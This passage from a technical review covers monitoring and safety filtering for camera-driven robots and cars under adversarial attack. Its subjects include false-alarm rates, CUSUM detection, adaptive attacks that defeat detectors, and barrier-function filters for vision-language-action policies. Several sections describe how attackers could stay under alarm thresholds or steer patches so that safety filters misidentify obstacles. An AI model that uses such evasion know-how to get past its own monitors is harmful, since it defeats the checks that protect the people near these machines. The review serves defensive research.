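| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | about 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

Here p is the attack frequency, t the share of attacked tasks that the detector flags, and f its false-alarm rate per task. In the middle row, catching every attack would add only five real alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise the share of alarms that are real from 0.9% to 49%.

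Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that it still applies, because most machine-learning detectors in that field have false-alarm rates of around 1%, with rare exceptions near 0.1%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used unsuitable performance measures, at least in part. It recommends calculating AUROC only up to a false-alarm rate that an operator could tolerate, which would make the measure more informative for robots too.

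The calculation treats attacks as evenly spread over tasks. In practice, a patch left on a bench affects every task there until someone removes it. Once an operator has confirmed one attack, further alarms from the same bench are much more likely to be real.

### Waiting for several suspicious frames

A common way to reduce false alarms is to require several flagged frames in a row. With a 1% per-frame false-alarm rate and independent errors, the chance that four frames in a row are all wrongly flagged is 0.01⁴, or 1 in 100 million. At 10 frames a second, that is about one false alarm every 2,800 hours. The rule also delays real alarms. If the detector flags 90% of attacked frames, it takes about half a second on average to get four in a row.

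However, errors in consecutive frames are rarely independent. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, gives the example of a reflective car, which causes the same error for as long as it stays in view, whereas rain may cause separate errors in an object's estimated position.

Suppose 1% of clean frames are still flagged overall, but each wrongly flagged frame has a 50% chance of being followed by another. Runs of four would then occur about every 160 seconds, instead of every 2,800 hours. A shiny mug on a workbench could cause such a run each time the arm passes it.

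Missed detections cluster too. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle. Collisions depended much more on how long the gaps in detection lasted than on the share of frames in which the car detected the other vehicle. An attack detector that flags 90% of attacked frames may likewise miss ten in a row rather than one in every ten.

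### Adding up small deviations

A cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) can combine evidence without requiring every frame to look suspicious. It uses the residual r, the difference between a measurement and its predicted value, such as the distance between the gripper's position in the image and the position calculated from the joints. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, give this version:

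$$S_0=0,\qquad S_{k+1}=\max(0,\;S_k+|r_k|-\delta)$$

The allowance δ is slightly larger than the average residual in normal operation, so the sum S tends to fall back to zero. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ, then resets S to zero.

For example, suppose δ is 1.5 centimetres and τ is 5 centimetres. A steady disagreement of 2.5 centimetres adds one centimetre per frame and triggers an alarm on the sixth frame. A disagreement of 10 centimetres triggers one on the first frame. One normal frame in the middle of an attack lowers the sum a little without erasing the earlier evidence.

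Urbina and colleagues tested CUSUM in a room-sized water treatment plant. In one attack, a pump kept adding acid while reporting that it had stopped. At the same false-alarm probability of 1%, CUSUM detected the attack, but a test that examined each residual separately did not.

They also propose measuring the most damage an attacker can do without triggering an alarm, at a given false alarm rate. In the gripper example, an attacker who knows the test can hold the disagreement at 1.5 centimetres forever, because the sum then stops growing. With a single-frame test and a threshold of 4 centimetres, the attacker could hold it at almost 4 centimetres.

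An attacker can also switch the attack on and off so that the sum falls between bursts. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) points out that strict limits on false alarms make this easier, because the operator must then set a high threshold. *Detect and Suppress* tests intermittent attacks on robots, with a patch that appears only 3 or 10 times per trial.

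If engineers know how a detector's scores are distributed with and without an attack, CUSUM can use likelihood ratios instead of residuals. Each ratio compares how probable the new score is under attack with how probable it is in normal operation. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, give an approximation for the delay when false alarms are rare:

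$$\text{delay in frames}\approx\frac{\ln\gamma}{I}$$

Here γ is the average number of frames between false alarms, and I is the average evidence per attacked frame, measured as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. At 10 frames a second with I = 2, one false alarm per hour implies a detection delay of about 5 frames, and one per 1,000 hours implies a delay of about 9. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer would therefore add less than half a second of delay.

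Correlation between successive scores can remove most of this advantage. In Polunchenko and Raghavan's model, each score X<sub>n</sub> keeps a fraction λ of the previous score and adds new noise. If an attack changes only the level the scores drift towards, the test should use X<sub>n</sub> − λX<sub>n−1</sub>, the part of each score that the previous one does not predict. Each frame then carries only (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) as much evidence about the change as an independent frame would. For λ = 0.9 this is one nineteenth, so the 9-frame delay grows to about 165 frames, or more than 16 seconds. A sudden jump is easier to detect, because strongly correlated scores rarely jump otherwise.

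Thresholds calculated as if frames were independent can be badly wrong, because reflections, clutter and lighting changes cause errors that persist from one frame to the next. Long recordings of normal operation are a better basis for setting thresholds, especially if they include these conditions.

### What the delay costs

A vehicle moving at speed v, with a detection delay t and braking deceleration a, needs this distance to stop:

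$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres during a half-second delay. Braking at 7 metres per second squared then takes about 64 metres, for a total of 79. If an obstacle were 64 metres away, a car that braked at once would just stop in time, while one that braked half a second later would hit it at about 52 kilometres per hour.

A robot arm moving at 30 centimetres per second covers 15 centimetres in the same half-second. If it can brake at 2 metres per second squared, it needs only about 2 centimetres more to stop. The delay is much less dangerous for the arm than for the car, but it accounts for almost nine-tenths of the arm's stopping distance, compared with a fifth of the car's. Faster detection would therefore help the arm more than stronger brakes.

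*AdROD* uses a simulated car approaching a stop sign with a patch on it to show the effect of waiting before starting a defence. The defence runs several randomly varied copies of the object detector to recover the sign. Running ten copies continuously cut the speed of a small onboard computer from 66.9 to 5.4 frames a second. In on-demand mode, the copies start only after the ordinary detector has lost the sign for several frames, so the normal computing load barely rises.

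At 20 camera updates a second, neither mode missed a stop at up to 35 kilometres per hour. At 40, the on-demand mode occasionally missed one, and it missed more when updates slowed to between 5 and 10 a second. At five updates a second, waiting for three frames takes 0.6 seconds, during which a vehicle at that speed travels almost 7 metres. The continuous mode missed none, even at the slowest update rate. The tests did not go above 40 kilometres per hour, so they provide little evidence about performance on motorways.

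Researchers can also test whether an alarm comes early enough for the vehicle to respond. *Dual Stress* (2026) tested a vehicle navigation monitor designed for safety rather than attacks. It reran 85 simulated collision scenarios with full braking as soon as the alarm sounded, and the vehicle avoided 82 of the collisions. It does not yet compare this with braking at times without an alarm, so some of the benefit may come from braking at all rather than from good timing.

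### Why researchers must attack their own detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors for images that an attacker had altered slightly to mislead a classifier. They considered attackers who did not know about the detector, attackers who knew its design but not its trained parameters, and attackers who knew both. Six detectors were much less effective than claimed even against attackers who did not know about them. Against attackers with full knowledge, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images.

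Some of the detectors used a second neural network to label images as normal or attacked. Carlini and Wagner defeated one of these by combining it with the original classifier and treating "attacked" as an extra label. They searched for images that the combined network assigned to a wrong but ordinary label. The search always succeeded on handwritten digits, with only slightly larger changes to the image than were needed to fool the classifier alone.

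Another detector randomly switched off parts of the classifier and measured how much the output varied. It appeared fairly robust against the first adaptive attack, catching 60% of the altered images. The attack was then changed so that each image had to mislead many random versions of the classifier at once, and it succeeded 98% of the time.

These were small images with changes spread across the whole picture, so the success rates do not carry over to patches on a workbench, but testing with a weak attack is risky in both cases. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. They concluded that such attacks cannot be automated and need careful tuning for each defence.

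*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends designing the attack after the defence is complete and scoring each image by the most successful attack against it. If one attack defeats a defence on 30% of images and a second defeats it on a different 30%, the defence fails on 60% of images, twice the rate measured with either attack alone.

The adaptive tests in *AdROD* show how hard the results can be to interpret. Researchers optimised a patch against copies of the detector generated by the defence itself, with only the random numbers used at runtime kept secret. The patch hid the stop sign in at most 25.7% of images, compared with 19.5% for a patch made without knowledge of the defence. But when they optimised against ten copies instead of two, the patch's success rate against the undefended detector also fell, from about 62% to 22%. The optimisation may have struggled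 with the harder problem, and a better attacker might succeed more often.

### Tramèr's link between detection and classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives another reason to doubt strong detection claims. It proves that anyone with a robust detector can build a robust classifier from it, though the classifier may be too slow to use.

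Suppose a detector system either labels an image or rejects it. It labels the clean image x correctly, and for every altered image within distance ε of x, it either rejects the image or gives the correct label. The new classifier handles an image x̂ that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 as follows:

1. Run the detector system on x̂. If it accepts the image, use its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and use that label.

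The search must succeed, because the clean image x is within range and the detector system accepts it. Any other image the search finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, which is at most ε/2 from x, so it lies within ε of x. The system is robust at that distance, so its label for that image is correct.

The search is usually far too slow to run, but it requires no new training data. Tramèr argues that current classifiers seem limited by data rather than computing power, so a detector that implies a record-breaking classifier deserves suspicion. He examined 14 published detectors, and 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One had a claimed accuracy of 75% against changes up to a certain size, which implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes up to half that size. The best real classifier scored 30% at the smaller size. Most of the 14 detectors had not been tested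 against adaptive attacks.

The proof needs a measure of distance in which a direct route is never longer than a detour, and Tramèr notes that patch size does not meet this requirement. If two copies of an image have small patches in opposite corners, each copy is one small patch away from the original, but only a patch spanning nearly the whole image could turn one copy into the other. The theorem therefore does not cover patches, though this does not make them easy to detect.

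### A trusted second sensor and a printed attack

The proof still holds when a trusted sensor is added. If the attacker can change the image but not the joint readings, the search can keep the readings fixed and vary only the image. However, the comparison with known classifiers no longer holds, because the implied classifier also has access to the joint readings. Engineers can calculate an arm's position from its joints without using the camera, so robust detection of a false arm position would not be very surprising. A claim to detect every false carrot position would still deserve suspicion, because the joint readings contain no information about where the carrot is.

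The proof has a different problem when the attack must work in print. A detector for physical attacks only has to handle images that a real object could produce, but the search in step 2 also covers images that no printer and camera could produce. The detector may accept one of these with the wrong label, so the implied classifier is no longer guaranteed to work.

Printing also makes the attacker's job harder, because one fixed pattern has to mislead the model and avoid the attack detector as the view changes. In an outdoor test of *AdROD*, a printed patch had no effect on the undefended object detector at 12 to 20 metres. It hid the stop sign in 78% of frames at 8 to 12 metres, in all frames at 4 to 8 metres, and in 46% of frames at under 4 metres.

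Attackers can prepare for such changes by optimising the pattern over many simulated distances, angles and lighting conditions, much as Carlini and Wagner optimised over random versions of a classifier. In a vehicle security challenge run by a third party, a camera recorded two of these patches at 20 kilometres per hour. The patches defeated the undefended detector in 76% and 72% of frames, and *AdROD* reduced this to between 22% and 35%. These figures are rough estimates because they appear to come from totals of 29 and 32 frames, or about three seconds of video for each patch, but they still show that printing and movement do not reliably stop an attack.

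### What a detector study should report

Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the share of attacks detected at a 1% false-alarm rate. That is a useful standard for comparing detectors on still images, but too lenient for a camera that runs all day. A study of a detector for robots or vehicles should report at least the following:

- False alarms per hour of normal operation as well as per frame, with the number of hours tested and a threshold chosen on separate data.
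- The share of attacks detected at that threshold, with rival detectors set to the same false-alarm rate. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam's combined monitor lost its apparent advantage once they did this.
- The share of alarms that would be real under several assumed attack frequencies.
- The time from the attack's first effect on the model to the alarm, including the slowest cases and the computing time on named hardware. *TrustVLA* usefully separates the cost of constant monitoring from the extra cost after an alarm.
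- How often responding to the alarm prevents harm, compared with the same response at times without an alarm.
- Results against several attacks designed after the detector was finished, including the most harm they cause without an alarm. The adaptive tests of the joint check are a start, but they covered one attack on one model.
- Results with printed or projected attacks at different distances, angles and light levels, with the number of trials for each.

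## Limiting commands before they reach the motors

A detector reduces harm only if it raises an alarm in time and the machine responds. Actuation gating can limit harm without an alarm because it checks each command against what the machine can safely do. The gate does not have to identify whether an adversarial patch, a dirty lens or a badly trained model caused a bad command. But it needs information about which commands are dangerous, and the more of that information comes from a camera, the more an attacker can influence the gate.

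### Fixed limits on speed, force and workspace

The simplest gates use no camera. Engineers set a maximum speed, a maximum force and a region the arm must not leave. The robot's controller enforces these limits using joint and force readings, which a patch cannot alter.

The energy of a moving arm grows with the square of its speed, so lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.25 metres per second cuts the energy of a collision to a quarter, but it also slows the robot's harmless work. A force limit acts later, because the force rises only after the arm touches something, and a force that is safe for a padded gripper may be dangerous if the gripper is holding a knife. A workspace limit protects a person standing outside the region but not a glass on the bench inside it. The gate needs data on the glass's position to protect it.

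### The control barrier function filter

A control barrier function, h, measures how much safety margin a machine has left. It is non-negative when the machine is safe. For an arm near an obstacle, h can be the distance between them minus a required margin. A filter based on h lets the arm approach, but ever more slowly as the margin runs out:

$$\dot h\ge-\gamma h$$

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and the gain γ sets how fast the arm may reduce h. If h starts at a positive value h₀ and the condition always holds, h stays at or above h₀e<sup>−γt</sup>, which approaches zero but never reaches it.

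The filter then looks for the command u closest to the model's command that meets this condition in the current state x:

$$u_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_u\lVert u-u_{\text{model}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\dot h(x,u)\ge-\gamma h(x)$$

If the model's command already meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that works.

Suppose an arm moves straight towards an obstacle at speed v. With a distance d and a margin of 5 centimetres, h = d − 0.05. Since h shrinks at the rate v, ḣ = −v, and the condition becomes

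$$v\le\gamma(d-0.05)$$

With a gain of 2 per second and the obstacle 15 centimetres away, the highest permitted speed is 2 × 0.10 = 0.2 metres per second. If the model commands 0.5 metres per second, the filter cuts the speed to 0.2 and keeps lowering it as the arm gets closer.

If an attack makes the obstacle seem 10 centimetres farther away, the filter allows 2 × 0.20 = 0.4 metres per second. The filter would stop the arm 5 centimetres short of where the obstacle seems to be, which is 5 centimetres past its real surface. The arm hits the obstacle after about 0.7 seconds.

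| Error in the measured distance | Speed allowed at 15 cm | Result if the model keeps commanding 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 m/s | The arm stays at least 5 cm away |
| 3 cm too far | 0.26 m/s | The arm stays at least 2 cm away |
| 10 cm too far | 0.4 m/s | Collision at 0.1 m/s |
| 30 cm too far | 0.5 m/s | Collision at 0.5 m/s |
| 10 cm too near | 0 | The arm stops 15 cm away |

The margin absorbs errors of up to 5 centimetres. With larger errors, the filter no longer prevents the collision, but it can still slow the arm. With a 10-centimetre error, the arm hits at a fifth of the speed the model commanded. The filter doesn't help when the error is 30 centimetres or when a patch hides the obstacle completely. The last row shows that an attacker can use the filter to stop the robot.

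This example assumes the arm changes speed instantly. If the arm can brake at 2 metres per second squared, slowing from 0.5 to 0.2 metres per second takes 0.15 seconds and about 5 centimetres, so a real filter has to include braking in h or start slowing the arm earlier.

### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, replaces the whole command instead of adjusting it. It pairs a high-performing controller that is too complex to verify fully with a simple one that engineers can verify. A decision module switches to the simple controller before it is too late for that controller to keep the machine safe.

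Suppose the simple controller brakes the same arm at 2 metres per second squared, and the module checks the distance to the obstacle every 50 milliseconds. At 0.5 metres per second, the arm covers 2.5 centimetres before the next check and needs 6.25 centimetres to brake. To preserve the 5-centimetre margin, the module has to switch to the simple controller once the distance falls below 13.75 centimetres. At 15 centimetres, it lets the full command through. At the next check, the distance is 12.5 centimetres, so the module switches and the arm stops 6.25 centimetres from the obstacle.

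The filter lets the model carry on with the task, whereas Simplex relies on a controller simple enough to verify. Both depend on the measured distance. With the same 10-centimetre error, this Simplex module would switch when the obstacle was really 2.5 centimetres away, and the arm would hit it at about 0.39 metres per second. That is faster than the filter's 0.1 metres per second because this module allows full speed until it switches.

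### Filters for vision-language-action models

In the worked example, the distance is already known, but a filter for a VLA has to find the obstacles itself. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this. None of the six papers described here tested its filter under a physical attack, so their results concern accidental collisions.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, introduced AEGIS, which protects one obstacle at a time:

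1. A vision-language model receives the instruction and an image from the policy's main camera. It names the object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton.
2. Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text descriptions, draws a box around that object.
3. Depth readings from the same camera and from a second sensor behind the scene turn the box into a cloud of points. The software discards the farthest 20% of them and keeps the largest cluster.
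4. AEGIS fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around those points and uses the gap between it and another ellipsoid around the robot's hand as h.

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, which they built by adding obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks. The filter substantially reduced collisions and raised average task success, since collisions often cause the arm to fail its task. But on the Long suite, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observe that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, where the policy behaves erratically.

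The AEGIS proof that the hand will not hit the obstacle assumes that the earlier steps have found the right object and enclosed all of it. AEGIS attributes most of the remaining collisions to failures of that assumption. Others happen because the filter covers only the hand, so the rest of the arm can still hit something. AEGIS also uses a gain of 10 per second, which lets the filter intervene late. In the worked case, that gain would leave the 0.5 command unchanged until the arm was 10 centimetres away, and a 10-centimetre error would lead to a collision at full speed.

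AEGIS locates the obstacle only at the start, which is not enough if the obstacle moves. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) keeps the same starting procedure but updates the obstacle's position every five control steps with optical flow, which follows small image features from frame to frame. Its filter also uses five ellipsoids to protect the gripper, wrist and forearm. In tests, a small SO-101 arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. The arm completed the task in 11 episodes with the filter and 13 without it.

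When no command satisfies all the constraints, Agarwal and Raghunathan's software executes the model's original command. That is a poor choice under attack, because the filter stops limiting commands when limits are most needed.

*Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a filter that treats every object as an obstacle except the one the robot is reaching for. A segmentation model outlines the objects in the camera image and updates their positions at every step. To identify the target, the filter reads a single attention head, one of many parallel attention calculations inside π0.5, and picks the object that has recently received the most attention relative to its size. If no object has a clear lead, the filter treats them all as obstacles. If no safe command exists, it triggers an emergency stop.

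Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO. With no filter, collisions occurred in 76.3% of episodes on average. A filter that located the obstacle only at the start barely helped, reducing this to 70.8%, while their own filter reduced it to 26.9%. The obstacles follow a set path that gets in the arm's way, which the paper describes as moving "adversarially", but nobody altered their appearance to mislead the model.

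Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, avoid having to name obstacles. They build a three-dimensional map of occupied space and calculate h throughout the free space by solving Poisson's equation:

$$\nabla^2h=f,\qquad f<0,\qquad h=0\ \text{on every obstacle surface}$$

In one dimension, with walls at 0 and L and f equal to a constant −c, the solution is h = (c/2)x(L − x). It is zero at both walls and highest halfway between them. Solving the same equation in three dimensions gives one smooth function that covers obstacles of any shape. The filter checks this function at several hundred points spread over the arm and whatever the gripper is holding. Leaving out the points on the held object raised the collision rate in simulation from 8.8% to 23.3%.

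In demonstrations, a real Franka arm avoided clutter, a person and a ball, using the map built from two lidars and two stereo cameras. The paper reports no success or collision rates for these demonstrations. The guarantee holds only if the map contains every obstacle in full and the motors closely follow the commanded speeds.

### Filtering a whole action chunk

Adjusting each command separately can make the arm jerk, and it deals with a collision only when the collision is close. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Safety*, therefore filter a whole action chunk. For the commands u₀, u₁ and so on in the chunk, their filter minimises

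$$\sum_k\lVert u_k-u_k^{\text{model}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k\lVert u_k-u_{k-1}\rVert^2+\rho\sum_k\xi_k$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad h_{k+1}\ge(1-\gamma)h_k-\xi_k,\qquad\xi_k\ge0$$

The first sum keeps the chunk close to the model's, and the second discourages sudden changes. In this version, γ is the share of the margin that the arm may use up in one step. The slack ξ<sub>k</sub> lets the filter break the safety condition, with a penalty set by ρ. The filter can therefore return a chunk even when none meets the condition, but that chunk may be unsafe.

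The evidence for this filter comes from one real-world scene. A π0 policy moving a bowl to a plate knocked over a fragile bottle without the filter, but went around the bottle when the filter was on. Cui and colleagues report collision rates only for policies without the filter. They do not give the filter's computing time or state how the robot measured its distance from the bottle. Because the filter runs once per chunk of actions, it cannot react to something that enters the robot's path partway through a chunk.

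*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies the correction earlier, while π0.5 is still refining the chunk from noise. After each refinement step, the software predicts where the chunk would take the hand and makes the smallest correction that avoids a collision. The remaining steps can then adapt the rest of the motion. The method's collision rate was 17.2% and its success rate 81.6%, compared with 22.1% and 68.1% for AEGIS when the policy controlled only the hand's position. But it received the obstacles' exact positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them, which may explain part of the improvement.

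The table compares the filters, using averages across the test conditions. Park and colleagues' row covers moving obstacles only.

| Filter | Collisions, without → with | Task success, without → with | Time per step | Shared with the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues (AEGIS) | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% | 0.36 ms, filter only | Main camera |
| Cui and colleagues | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not stated |
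| Park and colleagues | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% | 49.3 ms, with perception | Camera and model |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 2.2 ms at the 99th percentile, filter only | Camera |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 8.5 ms, with the Poisson solution | Not the lidars; cameras not stated |

The rates come from different obstacles and different definitions of a collision, so small differences between rows mean little. Two of the groups also tested AEGIS. Agarwal and Raghunathan measured a collision rate of 30.75% on stationary obstacles, close to the original figure. Wilkinson and colleagues found that collisions were three times as frequent with AEGIS as with their filter. The share of tasks completed without a collision was still about the same (54.4% with AEGIS and 52.1% with their filter), because their filter more often left the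 task unfinished.

All the reported times fit within the 50 milliseconds between commands at 20 commands a second. Park and colleagues' filter barely fits, and their test ran the policy on a separate graphics processor.

### When a patch misleads the filter as well

The filters should work best when a patch misleads only the policy. If h is correct, the safety condition restricts an unsafe command whether it results from an attack or from the policy's own error. AEGIS and the filter by Agarwal and Raghunathan both use the policy's camera but interpret its images with separate models, so a patch made for π0.5 might well leave Grounding DINO working.

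An attacked robot could still collide more often than the rates in the table suggest. An ordinary policy hits things by accident, but an attacker could deliberately exploit gaps in the filter's coverage, for example by steering the arm into an object that AEGIS did not identify or by hitting something with the elbow.

An attacker who knows about the filter could also target it. A printed patch hardly affects depth sensors, but both of these filters use the colour image to choose which shape to protect. A patch that makes the system misname the obstacle or misplace its bounding box would leave the real obstacle unprotected. Similar errors occur without an attacker. In 6 of 624 episodes, the vision-language model in Agarwal and Raghunathan's system gave the same plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected a different object.

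Park and colleagues' filter is more vulnerable because it uses the attention of the policy it checks to identify the target. If someone put an attention-drawing patch like those of Lu and colleagues on a vase, the filter might mistake the vase for the target and stop protecting it. If the patch were on a bare part of the bench, there might be no object that clearly received the most attention, so the filter would treat even the real target as an obstacle and the robot would get stuck. Nobody appears to have tested either case.

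Lidar makes Wilkinson and colleagues' map harder to attack with a printed pattern, but the map needs an exception for the object the arm has to touch. In their robot tests, YOLO, a camera-based object detector, finds the target and the place to put it, and the software clears both from the map. A patch that shifted one of YOLO's bounding boxes onto an obstacle would clear the obstacle from the map too, even though the lidars had measured it correctly. Limiting the cleared space to the known size of the target would reduce this risk.

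### Allowing for errors in the measurement

An engineer who knows how wrong a measurement can be may build that error into the filter. Agarwal and Raghunathan cite work by Sarah Dean and colleagues on such filters, which use a stricter condition:

$$\dot h(\hat x,u)-(a+b\lVert u\rVert)\ge-\gamma h(\hat x)$$

Here x̂ is the measured state, and a and b grow with the largest error allowed for. The term with b matters when the error also affects how a command changes the margin, for instance because the obstacle's direction is uncertain. In the worked case only the distance d̂ is uncertain, by at most ε, and the condition simplifies to

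$$v\le\gamma(\hat d-\varepsilon-0.05)$$

If the error is at most ε, d̂ − ε never exceeds the true distance, so the arm keeps its full 5-centimetre margin. With ε set to 3 centimetres and an accurate camera, the permitted speed at 15 centimetres falls from 0.2 to 0.14 metres per second, and the arm can get no closer than 8 centimetres.

If an attacker exceeds the bound, the guarantee no longer holds, but the filter can still prevent a collision. An error of E brings the arm towards a point 5 centimetres plus ε minus E from the obstacle. With ε at 3 centimetres, an error of 6 centimetres leaves 2 centimetres of clearance, while an error of 10 centimetres causes a collision at 0.04 metres per second. Setting ε to 10 centimetres would prevent that collision, but it would also keep the arm at least 15 centimetres from every obstacle when the camera was accurate, so few tasks on a cluttered bench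 would be possible.

ε should be based on the comparison between sensors described earlier rather than on clean measurements, because an attacker can cause larger errors than those measurements show. With an alarm tolerance of 2 centimetres and an unaffected second sensor accurate to within 1 centimetre, an undetected attack can shift the camera's estimate by at most 3 centimetres. The filter can absorb errors up to that size, and the alarm detects larger ones. This works only for obstacles that the camera has found, because the filter has no distance to correct when an obstacle is hidden.

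None of the filters in the table includes this kind of allowance for camera error, but Agarwal and Raghunathan measured how errors affect their filter. When they shifted the obstacle's ellipsoid by 25 millimetres, the filter kept 92.0% of its reduction in collisions, and at 50 millimetres it kept 72.6%. When they moved the obstacle and left the ellipsoid in place, it kept 82.1% and 27.6% at the same distances. An attacker could choose the most harmful direction, so an attack that shifts the position by the same amount might do more damage.

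### Emergency braking and distance rules for cars

Automatic emergency braking is the most familiar gate on a car. It estimates the time to collision by dividing the distance to the object ahead by the closing speed. If that time is too short, it brakes regardless of what the planner or driver has commanded.

Engineers set the threshold low so that the system does not brake when the driver could still steer away. As a result, the system often makes a collision less severe instead of preventing it. A car approaching a stationary object at 54 kilometres per hour needs about 16 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If it starts braking 15 metres away, one second before it would otherwise hit the object, it still hits the object at about 14 kilometres per hour.

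Emergency braking is useful against a patch only if it doesn't rely on the same sensor data as the planner. If a patch hides a stopped lorry from the planner's camera, a separate radar can still trigger the brakes, but a braking system that uses the same camera will probably fail too. Some radar-based systems may still miss the lorry because they give less weight to stationary objects to avoid braking for bridges and signs, which also reflect radio waves. Emergency braking also doesn't check the steering, so it would not stop a patch on the road from guiding a car out of its lane.

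Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, acts earlier. It sets out formal rules for keeping a safe distance, cutting in, giving way, driving where visibility is poor, and avoiding a crash that someone else has caused. For a car following another, the minimum distance is

$$d_{\min}=v_r\rho+\tfrac12a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

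or zero if this is negative. The rear car moves at v<sub>r</sub> and the front car at v<sub>f</sub>. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as possible, at b<sub>max</sub>. The rear car accelerates at a during its response time ρ and then brakes at b<sub>min</sub>. If the distance falls below the minimum, the rear car has to respond by braking at least that hard. The rule resembles a barrier function with h equal to the actual distance minus d<sub>min</sub>.

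Suppose both cars travel at 25 metres per second, with a response time of half a second, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 5 metres per second squared for the rear car and 8 for the front car. The minimum distance is then about 41 metres. If the cars are actually 30 metres apart but an attack makes the distance appear to be 45 metres, the rule allows the rear car to continue. If the front car then brakes fully, the rear car would hit it at about 38 kilometres per hour in the worst case.

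The formula takes distances and speeds as given, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the sensors. An RSS check that gets its list of objects from an attacked camera provides little protection against a patch that removes a car from the list. The check is more useful against attacks on the planner or on an end-to-end driving model, if its measurements come from a source other than the attacked component.

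### Wrong actions that keep a safe distance

A filter based on distance cannot detect whether the robot is doing the right thing. Huang and colleagues' attack made an arm pick up a knife instead of a carrot, and such a filter might even have helped the arm do so without knocking anything over. Cui and colleagues found that even without an attacker, policies often made stable, collision-free grasps of the wrong object in scenes with several similar ones.

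A false traffic sign causes the same problem on the road. A car can keep a safe distance from the car in front while stopping at a fake stop sign on a fast road, or while obeying a fake limit of 80 kilometres per hour on a street where the real limit is 50. Checking the sign against a map would help more than another distance rule.

Most of the robot filters also do not check the gripper's commands. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter adjusts the hand's movement and rotation, and English and colleagues' filter corrects only its movement. A backdoor such as DropVLA, which opens the gripper, could therefore make the robot drop a glass without breaking either filter's rules. Engineers could add a rule that stops the gripper from opening above a certain height while it holds something. This rule would need only the robot's joint and finger positions. A rule against picking up knives would be harder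 to enforce, because the gate would again depend on a camera to recognise one.

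## Stopping and other fallbacks, and what is in service

A fallback, the machine's response to an alarm, has to work in the scene that caused the alarm, often with the same suspect camera.

| Fallback | What it needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Enough time before the next hazard | The machine keeps acting on the false image, only more slowly |
| Ignore one sensor | Evidence of which sensor is wrong, and others that can do its job | The machine discards the correct sensor |
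| Change controller | A simpler controller whose inputs the attack has not reached | The simpler controller relies on the attacked camera too |
| Ask a remote operator | A working connection, a free operator and several seconds | The answer comes too late |
| Stop | A safe place to stop, and a load that stays safe when motion ends | The stationary machine becomes the hazard |

A machine can combine these fallbacks, and slowing down is a sensible first step because it leaves more time for the others. A robot arm can then retrace its recorded joint positions to a resting place without using a camera, although it might hit something that has since moved into its path. A car has no equivalent, because even a basic controller has to find the lane and the surrounding traffic.

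A remote operator is a good check on an adversarial patch, because a person can usually still interpret the scene in the image. The operator helps less against a fake sign that looks real. The operator may also be too slow on a fast road, since a car moving at 25 metres per second covers 125 metres in the five seconds an answer might take.

How certain an alarm needs to be depends on the harm that the fallback itself can do. Let q be the share of alarms that are real, H the harm from carrying on during an attack, and C the harm from the fallback. If the fallback prevents all of H, it is worth using when

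$$q>\frac{C}{H}$$

If stopping an arm over a bench does a thousandth of the harm of letting an attack continue, the arm should stop even when only 0.2% of its alarms are real. If stopping a car in a fast lane does a fifth of the harm of letting an attack continue, the car should stop only when at least 20% of its alarms are real. These ratios are invented, but they show why the same detector can justify stopping an arm but not a car. The car may still benefit from slowing a little, which does much less harm than stopping.

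### Minimal risk conditions and protective stops

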